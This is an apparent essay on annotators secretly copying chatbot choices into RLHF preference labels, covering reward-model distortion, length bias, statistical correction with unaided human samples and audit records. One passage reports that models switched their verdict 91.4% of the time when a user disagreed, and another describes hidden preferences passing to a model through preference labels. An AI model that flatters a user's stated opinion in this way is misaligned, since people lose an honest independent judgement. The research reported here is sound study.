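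A preference label records which of two existing responses won, so copying changes the winner but adds no text for the next model to imitate. A model trained on copied labels might stay as fluent and knowledgeable as before while judging more and more like its predecessor. The experiments on model collapse therefore don't show that copied labels would make a chatbot collapse. The MIT experiment covers only one step of the loop, from a fixed model's suggestions to people's labels. Wei and colleagues' work falls between training on generated text and training on labels, because people's choices decide which outputs the next model imitates.

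The remedies differ too. Against model collapse, researchers recommend keeping the original human data and adding generated data to it instead of replacing it. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), some studies find that this keeps errors within limits, while others argue that it only delays the decline and that each generation needs fresh human data.

The case for fresh data is stronger for preference labels than for written text. A novel from 1990 is still a good example of human writing, but a preference label from 2022 compares two answers from a chatbot that nobody uses any more. It can't show whether people would like how a newer model answers, so each generation of models needs some new comparisons from people who have not consulted a chatbot.

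## What is lost if the model judges better than the annotator?

A project may get better labels on factual items if its annotators copy a model that knows more than they do. On matters of taste or values, though, a copied label is only a prediction of what people would have chosen, even if it is accurate. In both cases, if the copying is secret, the project doesn't know which model produced the labels and wrongly treats them as an independent check on models, which wouldn't happen if it used AI feedback openly.

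### The case for not minding

The best-known evidence comes from *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023), which compared ChatGPT with Mechanical Turk workers who had good records. Both labelled the same 6,183 tweets and news articles using the same instructions. Tasks included deciding whether a text was about content moderation and whether it supported repealing a particular US internet law. Research assistants had already labelled the texts, and ChatGPT matched their labels about 25 percentage points more often than the crowdworkers did, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost. On those figures, a worker who secretly pasted every text into ChatGPT would have submitted better labels than one who followed the rules.

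Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained some Google models on human preference labels and others on labels from a larger model, then asked people to judge the results. People preferred the human-trained model's summaries to those of the starting model 73% of the time, and the AI-trained model's 71% of the time. For helpful conversation, the figures were 64% and 63%. When people compared the two trained models directly, they showed no significant preference for either. In conversations that invited harmful answers, people judged 88% of the AI-trained model's responses harmless, compared with 76% of the human-trained model's.

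Human labels are also noisy. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had people rate chatbot responses from 1 to 100, and found that only about a quarter of the variation in individual text ratings came from differences between the responses. The rest came from who was rating and from chance. Averaging about nine people's ratings per response brought reliability close to what the researchers call good. If one person's label is this noisy, and a model's label is cheaper and trains an equally good chatbot, it is fair to ask why it matters where a project's labels come from.

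Within about a week of an early draft of the ChatGPT study, Turkopticon, a group of Mechanical Turk workers who organise for better conditions, replied with *Beware the Hype* (2023). The group objected that the draft covered only tweets and had not been peer reviewed. A journal largely answered both objections that July by publishing a longer version that included news articles. Turkopticon also feared that the companies and researchers who post tasks would see workers as costs to cut. That worry is reasonable, but it doesn't affect whether the labels were accurate.

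Its other objections have held up better. They were that ChatGPT itself depended on people who had checked its outputs, and that a computer has no access to "our changing norms" about acceptable speech. The study's own method supports the first objection, because it used human judgements to show that a model could replace human annotators. Gilardi and colleagues defined accuracy as agreement with trained human annotators, and counted only texts on which two of those annotators had agreed. Lee and colleagues likewise relied on human evaluators to establish that AI feedback had worked.

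### How closely models and people agree

Recent studies disagree about how well models predict human preferences, partly because they make different comparisons. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a model's choices between arguments matched the majority of human participants 72.0% of the time, while two people agreed 56.0% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a majority is easier to match than one other person. If pairs of people agree 56% of the time, a single person could match the majority of a large group up to about 67% of the time. In a fairer test, the study left out one person at a time and compared both that person and the model with everyone else. The model did at least as well as the person 84.1% of the time, so it was the better predictor, though the study covered only one topic and one model.

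The literature review in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) also concludes, more generally, that well-prompted models match or exceed the level of agreement between people, even on subjective questions.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) found that, in eight Indian languages, models agreed with people less than people agreed with each other on three measures. It compared each model with one person at a time, which removes the advantage that a majority gives. On whether an answer met checkable requirements, the correlation between models and people was 0.418, or 88% of the correlation between two people. The share was 58% for whether the language was acceptable and 66% for hallucinations. The paper counts hallucinations as subjective, but whether an answer contains invented facts is at least partly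 checkable, so some of that gap may be human error.

The same paper includes 2,430 comparisons between answers to health questions, which are closer to preference labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, models scored 0.445 with one another and 0.128 with people. The dataset merges its human annotators into one reference, so there is no figure for agreement between two people. The result still shows that it would be misleading to treat agreement among models as evidence that they share people's preferences.

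Agreement also depends on how clear the item is. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), four people compared corrected sentences that three model judges had already compared. When the people reached a consensus, the models' label matched it 77.4% of the time if the models had been unanimous and 57.9% if they had split two to one. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) cites research in which model judges of harmfulness performed close to chance on prompts written to provoke harmful answers.

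A model will therefore often predict the majority's choice better than a single annotator does, particularly on clear items in English. A project can't assume this holds for its own items, and can find out only by having some people judge them unaided.

### A dosage and a song lyric

Even if the model predicts better, whether its prediction can replace a person's answer depends on what the answer is for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles an annotator may have. She may extend the designers' judgement to cases they have no time to consider. She may give evidence about a fact or about what a community believes. Or she may, as part of a representative group, have some authority to decide how the system should behave.

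One of Coyne's examples is whether a chatbot has given the right dose of a medicine. In an invented item, Response A gives the daily limit printed on the packet and Response B gives twice as much. The annotator's feelings about the dose don't matter, and if a model is more likely than the annotator to identify the correct limit, a label copied from it is more likely to be right. At the error rates in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, 1,000 copied labels would contain about 123 errors, and 1,000 labels from unaided newcomers would contain about 249. Insisting on the unaided labels would mean choosing worse data, and a chatbot trained on them might give more people the wrong dose.

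Coyne's example of a value-laden question is whether it is offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular music. Suppose a user asks for a verse that contains a slur. Response A prints the word and Response B masks it with asterisks, and 60% of people prefer B. Accuracy is usually measured as agreement with the majority. By that measure, a model that always picks the majority's preference is 100% accurate, while a randomly chosen annotator has a 60% chance of being right.

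But 100 people judging for themselves would give B about 60 votes, while 100 copied labels would give it all 100. Each copied label would correctly predict the majority's choice, but together they would misrepresent how divided people are. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 60–40 split corresponds to a difference of about 0.4 between the two scores. No finite difference fits a 100–0 split, so training would keep pushing the scores apart until something else stopped it. The reward model would learn that masking the word is obviously right, even though two in five people disagree.

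A model could predict both which response most people prefer and how opinion splits. Lee and colleagues trained on the model's probabilities, such as 0.6 for one response and 0.4 for the other, which a project can do when it uses AI feedback openly. An annotator who copies a chatbot's answer passes on only the choice. A model's prediction may also be more accurate than any one annotator's, but it doesn't record anyone's current preference, so it can go out of date. If opinion moved until 55% of people preferred the unmasked word, unaided annotators would begin to choose A more often, while the model would keep predicting the old majority until somebody retrained it on new human answers. This is Turkopticon's point about changing norms.

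There is some evidence that judges differ more in their priorities than in what they notice about the responses. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on separate qualities such as clarity and detail. Even when two models chose different overall winners, they agreed 85.9% of the time on which response had more of a given quality, though only 64.2% of the time for factual accuracy. Seven people who judged 23 selected cases showed the same pattern, with two of them agreeing on average on 92.3% of comparisons of separate qualities but only 62.1% of overall choices. The researchers had picked nearly all of those cases because the models disagreed about them, so low agreement on the overall choice was likely.

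Cao and colleagues then kept each model's judgements of the separate qualities and learned new weights for them from reference labels. Average agreement with those labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%. Some of the labels came from AI or benchmarks, so this agreement doesn't purely measure human preference. But the result shows what a preference label can add. Two readers may agree that one response is more detailed and the other more cautious, and the label records which quality mattered more. If an annotator copies the model's choice, the label records the model's priorities instead.

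The claim that preferences belong to people has limits too, because annotators may not be asked for their own preferences. OpenAI's InstructGPT team wrote that it was aligning the model to its own researchers' preferences, and it selected contractors partly for agreeing with them. Coyne thinks designers may reasonably decide for themselves on questions such as whether the chatbot should sound excited or neutral. In such cases, a model that follows their guidelines closely could label responses as well as a contractor, and the project should check its labels against the designers' own.

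A group of contractors may also be a poor sample of the public. Coyne argues that annotators can have authority only if they form a random or representative group and the designers agree to accept the group's decisions. Few annotation projects recruit that way. A good model might predict the country's view of the song lyric better than 40 freelancers could express it, but someone would still have to ask the public to know whether the prediction was right.

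### When there is no settled preference

All this assumes that annotators have preferences to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators give many ratings only because the task requires an answer. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion about, and may answer quite differently a few months later.

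Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had rated in PRISM, a public dataset in which people rated chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. The researchers examined 44 of these cases in which the prompt, response and model were exactly the same. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

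The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no real preference. Another 14 were constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For example, one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like mistakes in doing the task, and only one looked like a real preference that had not yet settled.

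The 57% figure comes from 44 cases in one dataset, all involving people who had contradicted themselves, so it doesn't mean that 57% of all preference labels are empty. The paper also reports that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude, but this is partly true by definition, because the researchers used the content to tell non-attitudes from constructed preferences. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

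The argument weakens the case for protecting unaided labels on items such as the greeting. If an annotator's rating could as easily have been 10 or 100, a project loses no information about her values when she copies a chatbot. But copying can still do harm, because a chatbot that always picks the longer greeting will make it look as though people prefer it too. For items like these, excluding the ratings or giving them less weight, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, is better than using either a copied label or a random one.

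Constructed preferences, by contrast, still contain some information. If someone chooses A in 75% of the contexts in which she meets an item, she has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues consider it defensible to train on that. She is also probably easy to influence, because a person who forms her view of the song lyric while reading the two responses will be more open to a chatbot's opinion than someone who made up her mind years ago. Her unsettled preference is therefore a reason to keep her from seeing the chatbot's answer until she has chosen.

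On some items, people's inconsistency looks more like error. PluriHarms, a second dataset in the paper, contains two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person gave the first a harm rating of 100 out of 100 and the second a 0. A model that rated both as very harmful would be more useful than that person, and few people would say it had overridden her values.

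The same argument also counts against the case for not minding chatbot use. If many human ratings are close to arbitrary, predicting them well does not show that a model has learned what people value. Ghafouri and colleagues extend their criticism to model judges for this reason. A model's agreement with human ratings on such items, whether high or low, does not show whether it can be trusted on others. A project can check which items have stable answers by showing some of them to the same people twice. That test works only if people judge unaided both times, since a chatbot would make them look consistent whether or not they had a preference.

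### The same labels, with and without disclosure

Suppose two projects each receive the same 1,000 labels on medicine questions. One openly asked a model for them, and the other paid annotators who all secretly asked that same model. Reward models trained in the same way on the two sets would be equally good, so the difference is not in accuracy. Nobody appears to have tested this comparison experimentally, but several consequences follow from what each team knows about the source of its labels.

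Only the staff of the open project know which model they used. If someone later discovers that this model gives outdated doses for children, they can find the affected labels and replace them. They can also show the model each pair in both orders and store the reasons it gives. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* describes a system that saves the steps behind each AI-made safety label so that people can inspect them. The other project has 1,000 labels marked "human", which may come from several chatbots and several versions of each, and its staff can't tell which model produced which label.

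The second project has also lost an independent check without knowing it. If its staff test an AI judge against the labels, and the judge is the same model as the annotators' chatbot, the wrong doses for children will count as correct. The open project may have no human check either, but its staff know this and can pay a pharmacist to label 200 items.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) shows how much can depend on knowing which labels came from humans. It treats human and AI labels as separate sources and defines bias as a difference between the two. If AI labels are mixed in with the human ones, the measured difference is smaller than the real one. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), many systems that use AI feedback keep some human supervision to anchor its quality. Covert copying weakens that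 supervision in particular.

The second project also paid for a measurement of what people think and did not receive it. At Lambert's prices, 1,000 human labels cost at least about $1,000 and 1,000 model labels cost less than $10, so the project paid at least about $990 extra for that measurement. Even if every copied label is right, the labels don't show what the annotators think, and the project's team may decide not to buy more human labels because it believes it already has them.

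An AI-made label on the song lyric is still a guess about what people would choose, even when the AI's role is disclosed, but a project that knows about it can also ask some people and describe its data honestly. Coyne warns that a company may say it trusted its annotators' judgement, and so appear to hand them some of the responsibility for its chatbot's behaviour, while keeping most of the control. If the annotators had secretly copied a chatbot, the company might say this in good faith, but it would be wrong about whose judgement it had trusted.

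## What do contaminated labels do to a reward model, and can they be corrected?

Contaminated labels can change which responses a reward model prefers while barely changing the accuracy figure that projects usually check. When Wu (2026) randomly flipped 10% of the training labels in *Aligning to Illusions*, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Labels copied from a chatbot could even raise measured accuracy, because their errors follow a pattern that a reward model can learn. A project can remove much of the resulting bias by having people relabel a few hundred randomly chosen pairs without help, but this fails if they secretly use a chatbot too.

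### Defending a choice one never made

Wu first tested whether annotators notice when a project gets their choice wrong. Fifty people from Prolific each compared 20 pairs of short responses from Anthropic's 2022 dataset. After half of the choices, a new page showed the participant's chosen response and asked for a written reason. For four of the 20 pairs, the page instead showed the rejected response under a heading that called it the participant's choice.

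Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people objected to none of their four. Psychologists call this choice blindness. One participant picked an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the rival answer, which claims that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

The 91% figure overstates how many people were fooled. Of the written reasons, 21% clearly drew on the swapped response, 34.5% described the response the person had originally chosen, and 35.5% were too vague to match either. Some participants may have written from memory without rereading, or noticed something odd and said nothing. During the task or in a questionnaire afterwards, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps.

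No chatbot advised these participants, so the experiment doesn't show how often assistance changes a label. It is another reason not to treat a written justification as proof of independent judgement, since people can sincerely defend a response they rejected a moment earlier.

Wu also tried a similar trick on 15 language models, telling them they had picked the other response. Nine almost never accepted this, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. But when Wu openly disagreed, telling a model that the response it had rejected was much better and asking it to reconsider, the typical model switched 91.4% of the time. So if an annotator tells a chatbot which response she prefers, it may just repeat her opinion and add reasons for it.

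### Flipping labels in the training data

To measure the effect on reward models, Wu took the full Anthropic dataset of 160,800 training pairs and swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. Wu trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion parameters) reward models on each version, then tested them on 8,552 other pairs with their original labels.

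The smaller model gave these results:

| Labels flipped | Loss of accuracy | Test pairs where the preferred response changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Wu also measured the reward margin, which is how much higher the chosen response scores than the rejected one on average. Flipping about 16% of labels halved the margin for the smaller model, and flipping about 33% halved it for the larger one.

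The margin falls faster than accuracy because random flips, like random clicking, weaken a preference without reversing it. If 95% of people prefer A and 16% of the labels flip, the score difference that fits the labels falls from 2.9 to 1.4, but A still scores higher.

A smaller margin does not necessarily make a reward model worse. Halving every score would leave the ranking of responses intact, and less confident scores are the right response to noisier labels. Changes in the ranking are more worrying. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model reversed its ranking on 11.3% of test pairs, but accuracy hardly moved because roughly 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of those reversals might have happened without the flipped labels, since small models trained on slightly different clean data can also rank close pairs differently.

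The reward models also relied more on length as the labels got worse. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped. Wu also reports 0.39 at 50%, but that is a rank correlation, and the measure used for the first two figures was 0.15 at that level.

These percentages exclude mistakes that were already in the data, which Wu estimates at 10–15% of the labels. Production reward models are also much larger than the two in the experiment, and the larger of those two tolerated more flipped labels.

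### Close pairs and the best of 64

Wu also chose 30% of the labels to flip by margin. Flipping the labels of the pairs with the largest margins left the reward signal mostly intact, while flipping those with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it in both models. In the smaller model, the preferred response changed on 23% of test pairs in the first case and 40% in the second, almost as many as when half of all labels were flipped at random.

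Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns disproportionately from close pairs. If the model already gives the chosen response a 95% chance of winning, a correct label changes the scores by an amount proportional to 0.05, compared with 0.5 when it gives each response a 50% chance.

That can't be the whole explanation, because a wrong label on the clear pair would produce a correction proportional to 0.95. Perhaps the obvious differences that decide clear pairs also appear in many other pairs, whose correct labels outweigh the wrong ones. The subtle differences that decide close pairs may appear in fewer. Wu tested only one dataset and one rate of selective flipping, so the result needs repeating. If it holds, it is bad news for annotation projects, because annotators are also most tempted to use a chatbot on difficult items.

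In the last experiment, Wu used the reward models for best-of-N selection. A chatbot wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest from the first one, two, four and so on up to all 64. Wu then scored the picks with the reward model trained on unflipped labels. With unflipped labels, picking the best of 64 raised this score by 0.335. The gain shrank as more labels were flipped, and disappeared at 50%.

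Every reward model gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, including the one trained with half its labels wrong. Wu calls this an illusion of improvement, but it would happen with any scores, even random ones. The highest of 64 random numbers from a bell curve is typically about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. A reward model's rising scores for its own picks are therefore not evidence that it works.

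The zero gain at 50% is also unsurprising, since those labels contain no information. The decline at lower rates is more informative, but people didn't judge the chosen responses, so the experiment only shows how far the selections moved from those of the clean reward model, which has its own faults.

### Why copied labels behave differently

Random errors vary unpredictably from item to item, while systematic errors push labels in the same direction. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that both can distort later analyses even when accuracy and agreement are high. Unlike Wu's random flips, copied labels contain a pattern that a reward model could use to predict them, because a chatbot that favors long answers tends to choose them consistently.

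Suppose people choose the longer of two answers 52% of the time. The table shows what happens if 30% of the labels, in both the training and test data, are flipped or copied:

| Labels | Longer answer wins | Score difference that fits |
|---|---|---|
| All unaided | 52.0% | 0.08 |
| 30% flipped at random | 50.8% | 0.03 |
| 30% copied from a model that always picks the longer answer | 66.4% | 0.68 |

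A reward model that always prefers the longer answer would be 52% accurate on the unaided test labels and 66.4% accurate on the contaminated ones. The project would see a large improvement on the contaminated labels, but people who judge for themselves would still agree with the model only 52% of the time. The model would also have learned a preference for length more than eight times as strong as people's.

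Wu kept the test labels clean, but a real project usually gets its training and test labels from the same annotators. Flipping 10% of the test labels as well would have lowered measured accuracy by about 4 points instead of 0.9, so random errors might be easier to notice in practice than Wu's results suggest. Labels copied from a chatbot, however, can raise measured accuracy. Wu also found that random flips made reward models less confident without making them confidently wrong more often. Copied labels could well produce confident mistakes, but Wu did not test this.

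Overall accuracy is a poor guide to the harm from systematic errors. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulates an annotator who is 93.8% accurate but misses 3% of positive cases in one group and 30% in another. If 20% of each group were truly positive, she would report 19.4% in the first and 14% in the second. Another simulated annotator is only 85.0% accurate, but her errors are random, so they would make a real difference between the groups harder to see but wouldn't create a false one.

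Later training can magnify a small shift in preferences shared across annotators. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through the mathematics for annotators under stress, but it applies to any shared influence. If annotators' preferences between two responses move from 50–50 to 53–47, the fitted score difference rises by 0.12. RLHF normally penalises a chatbot for moving too far from its starting point. With a penalty strength of 0.1, an ideally trained chatbot's odds of giving the favoured response over the other would more than triple. Real training is less exact, and nobody has measured this effect for copied labels.

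### Experiments with a model's labels

Nobody appears to have trained a reward model on labels that annotators secretly copied from a chatbot. The closest experiments use labels known to come from a model, which should have the same kinds of errors.

In *RLCD* (2023), a preference model trained on labels from a language model with 7 billion parameters matched people's choices on 60.6% of helpfulness comparisons but only 35.6% of harmlessness comparisons. Guessing would match 50%, so on harmlessness the preference model usually favoured the response that people had rejected. Random errors would have to flip more than half the labels to cause this. However, the preference model gave people's choices an average probability of 0.492, so it was not confident in its errors, and the labelling model was very weak by current standards.

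Models perform better when they are trained on AI labels that match people's more closely. Lee and colleagues found that labels from a large Google model, given their best prompt, matched people's on 78.0% of summary comparisons, while labels from the smallest model they tried matched on 62.7%. People agree with one another on an estimated 73–77% of such comparisons. Lee and colleagues also trained two chatbots that differed only in how well the AI labels matched people's, and the one with the better labels won significantly more often. Human evaluators liked the summariser trained on AI labels about as much as the one trained on human labels, so the labelling model's systematic errors don't always do noticeable harm.

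Extra labels can't remove those errors, however. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, trained text classifiers on labels from small Qwen models. They split a classifier's error into a part that shrinks with more data and a part, caused by differences between the model's labels and the true ones, that doesn't. The model's labels worked almost as well as the correct ones on film reviews, but on political statements they lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 71.5%.

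Lu and Smith also tried replacing the most doubtful labels with correct ones. Replacing the labels the model was least confident about did not help on the political statements, where accuracy was 71.1%. Accuracy rose to 81.6% when they instead asked the model several times, with different examples in the prompt, and replaced the labels on which its answers varied. This method would miss errors that the model makes consistently.

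Labels might also carry preferences unrelated to the text. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, instructed a model to love a particular animal and used it to choose between lists of numbers. Training a second copy of the model on those choices shifted its preferences towards the same animal, and training on the reversed choices shifted them away. The effect was clearer for cats and lions than for pandas. The researchers built the labels to exaggerate the difference between the animal-loving model and a neutral one, so the signal is much stronger than in a chatbot's ordinary choices.

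Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect without that exaggeration, but it was small and unreliable, appearing in 17 of 48 combinations of models, animals and kinds of text. A typical shift changed the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%. They did not detect the effect when the judge came from another model family. In both experiments, the judge scored each text by the probability it assigned to the wording. An annotator instead asks a chatbot for an opinion, so it is unclear whether copied labels could pass on hidden preferences in this way.

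### Correcting an average

If people also judge a random sample of the same pairs, a project can use their judgments to estimate the model's bias and subtract it. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes it as accepting the model's bias and correcting for it, instead of trying to build a better judge.

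Suppose a model labels 10,000 pairs and picks the longer answer in 62% of them. This is a realistic figure, since Bharadwaj and colleagues found that models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time. The project draws 500 of the pairs at random and asks people to label them without help. On these 500 pairs, the model picks the longer answer 60% of the time and people pick it 52% of the time. The model therefore overstates the preference for length by 8 points, and the corrected estimate for all the pairs is

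$$62\%-(60\%-52\%)=54\%$$

The estimate is a little higher than the sample's 52% because, by chance, the model chose the longer answer slightly less often in the sample than in the full set. People would probably have chosen it a little more often across the full set too.

The uncertainty depends mainly on how often the model and people disagree. If they disagree on a fifth of the 500 pairs, the 8-point difference means that the model picked the longer answer and people the shorter one on 14% of pairs, and the reverse happened on 6%. The variance of the difference on one pair is then 0.20 − 0.08², or about 0.194, so the standard error over 500 pairs is √(0.194/500), or 1.97 points. Sampling error in the 10,000 model labels raises the total to about 2.0 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 50% to 58%.

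The 500 human labels alone give a standard error of 2.2 points, so the 10,000 model labels add only about as much precision as 100 more human labels would. If the model and people disagreed on 5% of pairs, the standard error would fall to about 1.1 points, about what 2,000 human labels would give. Model labels therefore add more precision the more often the model agrees with people.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) offers another way to use the same sample, which is to estimate how often a judge gives a verdict when people give it and when they don't. In this example, the model picks the longer answer on 88.5% of the pairs where people prefer it and on 29.2% of the pairs where people prefer the shorter one. If the model picks the longer answer on 62% of all pairs, people would prefer it on about 55%, which is well within the margin of error of the first estimate.

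Removing an LLM judge's preference for length without checking whether people share it can make the judge less accurate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested this on human-rated summaries, where people also tended to prefer longer ones. Removing the length preference reduced the judge's success at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43.

A corrected average doesn't show which of the 6,200 labels favouring the longer answer are wrong, and it may hide differences between topics. If the 500 pairs covered ten topics equally, each topic would have only 50 pairs, and the standard error of each topic's correction would be about 6 points.

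### Correcting the training

To train a chatbot, a project has to correct the loss instead of an average. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* does this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference labels without a separate reward model. The corrected loss has the same structure as the calculation above:

$$L_{\text{corrected}}=L_{\text{AI labels, full set}}-\left(L_{\text{AI labels, sample}}-L_{\text{human labels, sample}}\right)$$

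When the AI and the person agree about a pair in the sample, the two losses in the brackets cancel. Suppose the person chooses A for the tenant's deposit and the AI chooses B. The losses in the original deposit example were 0.31 for A and 1.31 for B, so the pair adds 1.00 to the estimated bias. Training on the corrected loss then favours A on this pair and on others like it. A separate reward model could use the same correction, because its loss has the same form.

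The human labels may come from an older dataset with a different chatbot's responses, so the framework gives more weight to pairs that the current chatbot would be likely to produce. The two chatbots' responses must overlap to some extent, because weighting cannot make up for kinds of responses that are missing from the human-labeled sample.

The paper proves a limit on how far the trained chatbot can fall short of the best possible one. One part of this limit shrinks as the number of AI labels grows, and another shrinks with more human labels or fewer disagreements. Cutting disagreement from 40% to 10% shrinks the second part as much as collecting four times as many human labels. The proof assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that the human labels reflect what people prefer. A second method in the paper, based on estimated preference probabilities, doesn't need the Bradley-Terry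 model and tolerates more error in the weights.

To test the DPO version, the researchers mostly flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate AI errors, then restored the correct labels for a fifth of the pairs. In one further test, a small Qwen model supplied the AI labels and a much larger one stood in for people. The table shows how often the trained chatbot's answers beat the reference answers, according to a language model:

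| Task and source of the errors | Labels mixed, no correction | Corrected | All labels right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, small model's labels | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

With random flips, the correction recovered about 90% of the performance lost to bad labels. With a real model's labels it recovered about 60%, although the error rate was nearly the same (the two Qwen models disagreed on 38% of pairs). Consistent errors may be harder to correct than random ones, but this is a single comparison and other parts of the set-up also changed. The DPO tests also don't include a chatbot trained only on the correctly labelled fifth. The worked example suggests this omission matters, since labels that differ from people's so often may add little to the human ones.

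The method suits covert use because it doesn't require anyone to know who copied. A project can treat its whole suspect dataset as the biased source, pick 500 pairs at random, and have new annotators judge them under supervision. The difference between the old and new labels then measures the combined effect of copying, carelessness and anything else that went wrong.

### When the human sample is contaminated too

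The correction depends entirely on the human sample. If those annotators copy some of their labels from the same model, the measured bias shrinks by the share they copy. In the worked example, the estimates become:

| Share of the "human" labels copied | Longer answer in the human sample | Measured bias | Corrected estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 8 points | 54% | 2.0 points |
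| A quarter | 54% | 6 points | 56% | 1.8 points |
| Half | 56% | 4 points | 58% | 1.5 points |
| All | 60% | None | 62% | 0.5 points |

As more annotators copy the model, the estimate gets worse but its standard error falls, because copied labels agree with the model. If half the annotators copy, the confidence interval runs from about 55% to 61%, which excludes 54%. If all of them copy, the project gets the model's original 62% again, with an interval of about 61% to 63%, and may conclude that its model has no length bias.

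A little copying does limited harm. If 16% of the sample's labels were copied, about the estimated rate of chatbot use that remained under Veselovsky and colleagues' strictest measures, the corrected estimate would be 55.3%, and the project would still have removed most of the bias. Copying from a different chatbot than the one that labelled the full set would not necessarily do less harm, because chatbots from different companies can share a bias toward long answers.

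A project should therefore spend its strongest precautions on this small sample. It could have annotators work in a supervised room without their phones, and pay them by the hour with no time limit per item. This would be too expensive for 10,000 pairs but may be affordable for 500. The project must also choose the pairs at random and not let annotators skip the difficult ones, because the model's errors on easy pairs may be a poor guide to its errors on hard ones. Reaching a standard error of 1 point in the example would take about 2,500 pairs.

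### Records for an audit

An auditor can do little with a file that contains only prompts, responses and final choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write that preference datasets often include timestamps and sometimes identify the annotator, but often lack detailed logs of how tasks were assigned. Nobody appears to have published a standard for recording AI assistance, but the corrections above and the experiments on assistance suggest what it should cover:

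| Record | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|
| A pseudonymous identifier for each annotator | Whether a shift comes from a few people or from everyone |
| The time of each label and the guidelines in force | Whether many people's choices changed at once |
| The first choice, the assistance shown and the final choice | How often assistance changed someone's mind |
| The assisting model's name, version and instructions | Which labels to recheck if the model turns out to have a fault |
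| Who worked with and without assistance, and how the project assigned them | How far assistance moved the labels overall |
| How the project supervised the unassisted sample | How far to trust the correction |

Calculating the standard error also requires identifiers when the same person supplies several labels. The 2.0-point standard error assumes that the 500 labels are independent, but suppose 20 people each supplied 25 of them and each person's differences from the model are correlated at 0.1. A standard formula that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use for clustered annotators multiplies the variance by 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4, which raises the standard error to about 3.7 points.

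A project that allows AI assistance should choose at random which items get it. If annotators can ask for help when they want it, the assisted items will probably be harder, and an auditor could mistake that difference for an effect of the assistance. The project should also keep the unassisted group after launch.

Covert chatbot use doesn't appear in the project's tool logs, but the project can ask several popular chatbots to judge a sample of its items during annotation and save their answers. The tests for copying described earlier need these answers, which may be impossible to recreate once a company withdraws the chatbot. Timestamps can also show whether many annotators' choices shifted in the same direction in the week a popular chatbot got a new version. If they did, and the guidelines and the responses being judged stayed the same, an auditor has good reason to relabel some of the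 items labeled that week under supervision.
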